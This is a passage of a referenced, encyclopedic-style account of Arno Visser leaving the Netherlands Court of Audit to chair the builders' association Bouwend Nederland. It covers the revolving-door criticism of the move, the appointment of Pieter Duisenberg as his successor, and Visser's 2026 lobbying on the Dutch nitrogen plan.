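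This explains why the new post attracted him, but not whether anything at the Court made him want to leave. There is no sign of a quarrel. Irrgang, speaking for both remaining Board members, said Visser had defended the independent audit of public money "like a lion".

The King granted Visser an honourable discharge from 1 January 2023. Visser signed the letter of 6 December 2022 informing the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) of the vacancy. On 15 December he stood down at an extraordinary meeting of the Board. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit, it was the first Board meeting since 1814 to which all staff were invited. He formally remained in office until 31 December.

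The Court also said that he was the first President since 1814 to leave for a reason other than retirement or death. Board members have no fixed term, so a President can make the post the last of their career. Saskia Stuiveling had been on the Board for 31 years when she retired. Visser left after just over seven years as President, young enough to take another demanding job. If the Court is right, the question of what job a President may take next had hardly come up before.

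### Criticism of the move

The columnist Menno Tamminga (2022) wrote in *Bij ons in Den Haag* on 7 December that the watchdog was becoming a lapdog. He said he would give Visser the prize for the quietest move from the public sector to a business lobby, if there were one. He argued that the builders had asked Visser because a former alderman and VVD member of the House was useful to have around in The Hague, not because of his thorough audits of the €353 billion that the central government spends.

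Tamminga also explained that nitrogen emissions had replaced money as the builders' main problem, because politicians had just announced large investments in housing and roads. He thought Visser would have to gain or keep access to senior officials, ministers and Prime Minister Rutte, a fellow VVD member.

Visser was one of several examples in the column. Focco Vijselaar, who had arranged state aid for companies at the Ministry of Economic Affairs during the pandemic, was leaving for the employers' federation VNO-NCW. Former politicians chaired the associations of farmers, banks and energy companies. People also moved in the other direction. The Minister of Agriculture, Piet Adema, had previously chaired an association of housebuilders.

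Bouwend Nederland's earlier choices support Tamminga's argument. Its chairman at the time, Maxime Verhagen, was a former Minister of Economic Affairs. He had succeeded Brinkman, a fellow Christian Democrat who had been in government in the 1980s, according to DutchNews.nl's *Former economic affairs minister takes over as builders’ lobby chief* (2013). An association that picks three former politicians in a row presumably values political experience. But Tamminga gave no evidence of what Bouwend Nederland had asked of Visser in particular. Visser's ten years of auditing ministries could also be useful to an industry that builds roads and railways for them.

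Tamminga's column includes no response from Visser, the Court or Bouwend Nederland, and no later reply is known. Visser could have responded in his farewell interviews, which the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Geïntegreerd Verslag 2022* (2023) lists as *De Telegraaf* on 8 December, the radio programme *Spraakmakers* on 13 December and *EW* on 14 December. The report gives their subject only as his departure and his years at the Court, so the criticism may have come up. His statement from November, which Tamminga did not quote, is the closest thing to an answer.

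It is also unclear whether Visser had to observe a waiting period before he joined a lobby. The Court mentioned no such rule when it announced his resignation and new post together. Neither did Tamminga, although a broken rule would have been his best argument. Their silence suggests that probably no such rule applied to the office.

Tamminga's concern was what Visser would do after he left. Another possible concern is whether the prospect of the job affected his last months at the Court. In 2022 the Court published several pieces of work that mattered to builders, including a report on the housing shortage in June, a letter on the infrastructure ministry's draft budget in October, and a report in December on a fund that helps homeowners make their houses more sustainable. The Court lists the audits from which Board members withdrew that year because of a possible conflict of interest. For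 Visser it lists only an audit of forensic care, from which he withdrew because of his earlier work in parliament and his membership of the RSJ, an advisory council on criminal justice.

Nobody has published when Visser and Bouwend Nederland started talking, so the first two publications may have come out before any contact. The report on the fund came out six weeks after he announced his new job. It concluded that the fund did less to make homes sustainable than subsidies with a similar aim, and builders would presumably get the work under either scheme. The Board also decides jointly, so Visser could not have shaped the result alone. The risk of a conflict of interest therefore looks small. Still, none of the reasons for withdrawal on the Court's list concerns a future employer.

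### Eight months with an acting President

Irrgang became acting President on 1 January 2023, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2022* (2023). He and Barbara Joziasse led the Court as a Board of two for eight months, including Accountability Day in May. The cabinet never appointed Irrgang President. Visser's successor is Pieter Duisenberg.

The Board settled its recommendation list on 22 March and sent it to the House the next day. According to the papers of the Tweede Kamer, the list had four names, the legal minimum. Duisenberg, who chaired the association of Dutch universities, came first, followed by Rosemarijn Vermeij, chair of a committee on the future of disability benefits, and two professors, the health economist Xander Koolman and the economist Barbara Baarsma.

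Duisenberg, like Visser, had been a member of the House for the VVD. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *House of Representatives nominates Pieter Duisenberg* (2023), he had campaigned there for effective control of public spending and proposed ways for parliament to examine the government's accounts better. Apart from the TBS inquiry, Visser's work as a member of parliament had been less closely linked to the Court's.

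The five members who interviewed the candidates came from D66, the Christian Democrats, GroenLinks, the Labour Party and a small group around the independent member Wybren van Haga. None was from the VVD. They spoke to each of the four candidates separately on 14 April. Their criteria included an affinity with finance and business economics, a feel for politics and public administration, and research experience. According to its letter of 20 April to the Tweede Kamer, the Public Expenditure Committee kept the Court's first three names in the same order, and only Baarsma dropped off the list.

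The House adopted the nomination on 9 May. The cabinet then approved Duisenberg as a member and President of the Board, on the proposal of Interior Minister Hanke Bruins Slot, who had consulted the Board (Netherlands Court of Audit (2023)). The cabinet had promoted Visser from within the Board in 2015, but this time it chose the newcomer over both sitting members. The Court did not explain this choice in its announcement.

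The committee's letter was about an ordinary seat, but its first choice immediately became President. The House had therefore nominated the next President without any formal say in the presidency. This may be one reason the committee asked for such a say in October 2023. In its letter from the Tweede Kamer, it told the Minister of Finance that it had set up a group to review the appointment procedure on 6 July, less than two months after the House's decision.

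Duisenberg's appointment took effect on Friday, 1 September 2023. On Tuesday, 5 September, the Board held an extraordinary meeting at which Irrgang, its longest-serving member, welcomed him. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Pieter Duisenberg starts as the new president* (2023) describes this meeting as his appointment. But appointments are made by royal decree, not by the Board, so the meeting was his installation.

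The seat had been empty for eight months, three months longer than Kees Vendrik's seat in 2017. Duisenberg signed the foreword to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025* as President, so he was still in office when the Court reported on that year.

### Chairman of Bouwend Nederland

Visser succeeded Verhagen as chairman of Bouwend Nederland, probably early in 2023. The exact date is unclear, but Verhagen still held the post on 7 December 2022, and Visser left the Court at the end of that month.

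In the autumn of 2026 Visser, still the association's chairman, was speaking publicly about nitrogen, the problem Tamminga had named. Nitrogen from manure and exhaust fumes damages nature, and courts have blocked building permits because of it. Gore-Langton (2026) explained in *Nitrogen law falls short for farmers but may help housebuilding* that almost any building project that emits nitrogen needs a nature permit. Builders therefore have an interest in how much other sectors, above all farming, cut their emissions.

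The cabinet had agreed on a plan for such reductions in June, and in September the PBL, the government's environmental assessment agency, published its calculations of the plan's expected effects. Visser said the calculations confirmed the association's view that the plan would get the country out of the impasse, and that nobody could interpret the report as a call to reconsider it (Nieuws.nl's *Bouwers* (2026)). He called for progress and implementation. He had made similar calls at the Court, where he complained that politicians preferred making plans to carrying them out, but he now spoke for an industry that stood to gain from the plan.

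The plan came under pressure in late October, when the cabinet needed support for its tax proposals. The farmers' party BBB, negotiating alongside the right-wing JA21 and the Christian SGP, wanted crucial parts of the nitrogen plan removed in return. Among other things, it wanted livestock farmers to be allowed to keep more cows. Visser said that BBB's proposal would bring everything to a standstill again. He urged the cabinet to reject it, calling it an "offer you must refuse", according to *Voorstellen JA21, BBB en SGP funest voor woningzoekenden*, an article on the Dutch opinion site Joop. Jan Willem Erisman, a professor of environment and sustainability, also said that the three parties' proposals would not end the nitrogen crisis.

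Tamminga had correctly predicted which problem would occupy Visser. But Tamminga's main concern was influence behind closed doors, and Visser's statements to the press are not evidence for or against that. The political situation had also changed since the column, as the minister in charge of the nitrogen plan, Jaimi van Essen, belonged to D66 rather than Visser's party.

On 3 November the cabinet sent the House its bill to replace the existing nitrogen targets with emission targets for agriculture, industry and transport. The wider package also includes a minimum threshold for nitrogen calculations from 1 July 2027, according to the government announcement *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). By 2035, farmers would have to emit 42 to 46 per cent less than in 2019.

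Visser was pleased that the cabinet had stayed on course with its nitrogen plans. He said that people looking for a home, builders and farmers all wanted to get out of the impasse, according to a newspaper item relayed by Drimble's *Bouwend Nederland blij met koers kabinet in stikstofplannen* (2026) on 4 November. The main farmers' organisation, LTO, still had fundamental objections, while Greenpeace accused the cabinet of ignoring a court ruling that Greenpeace had won against the state in 2025. The cabinet has no majority and needs opposition votes to pass the bill.
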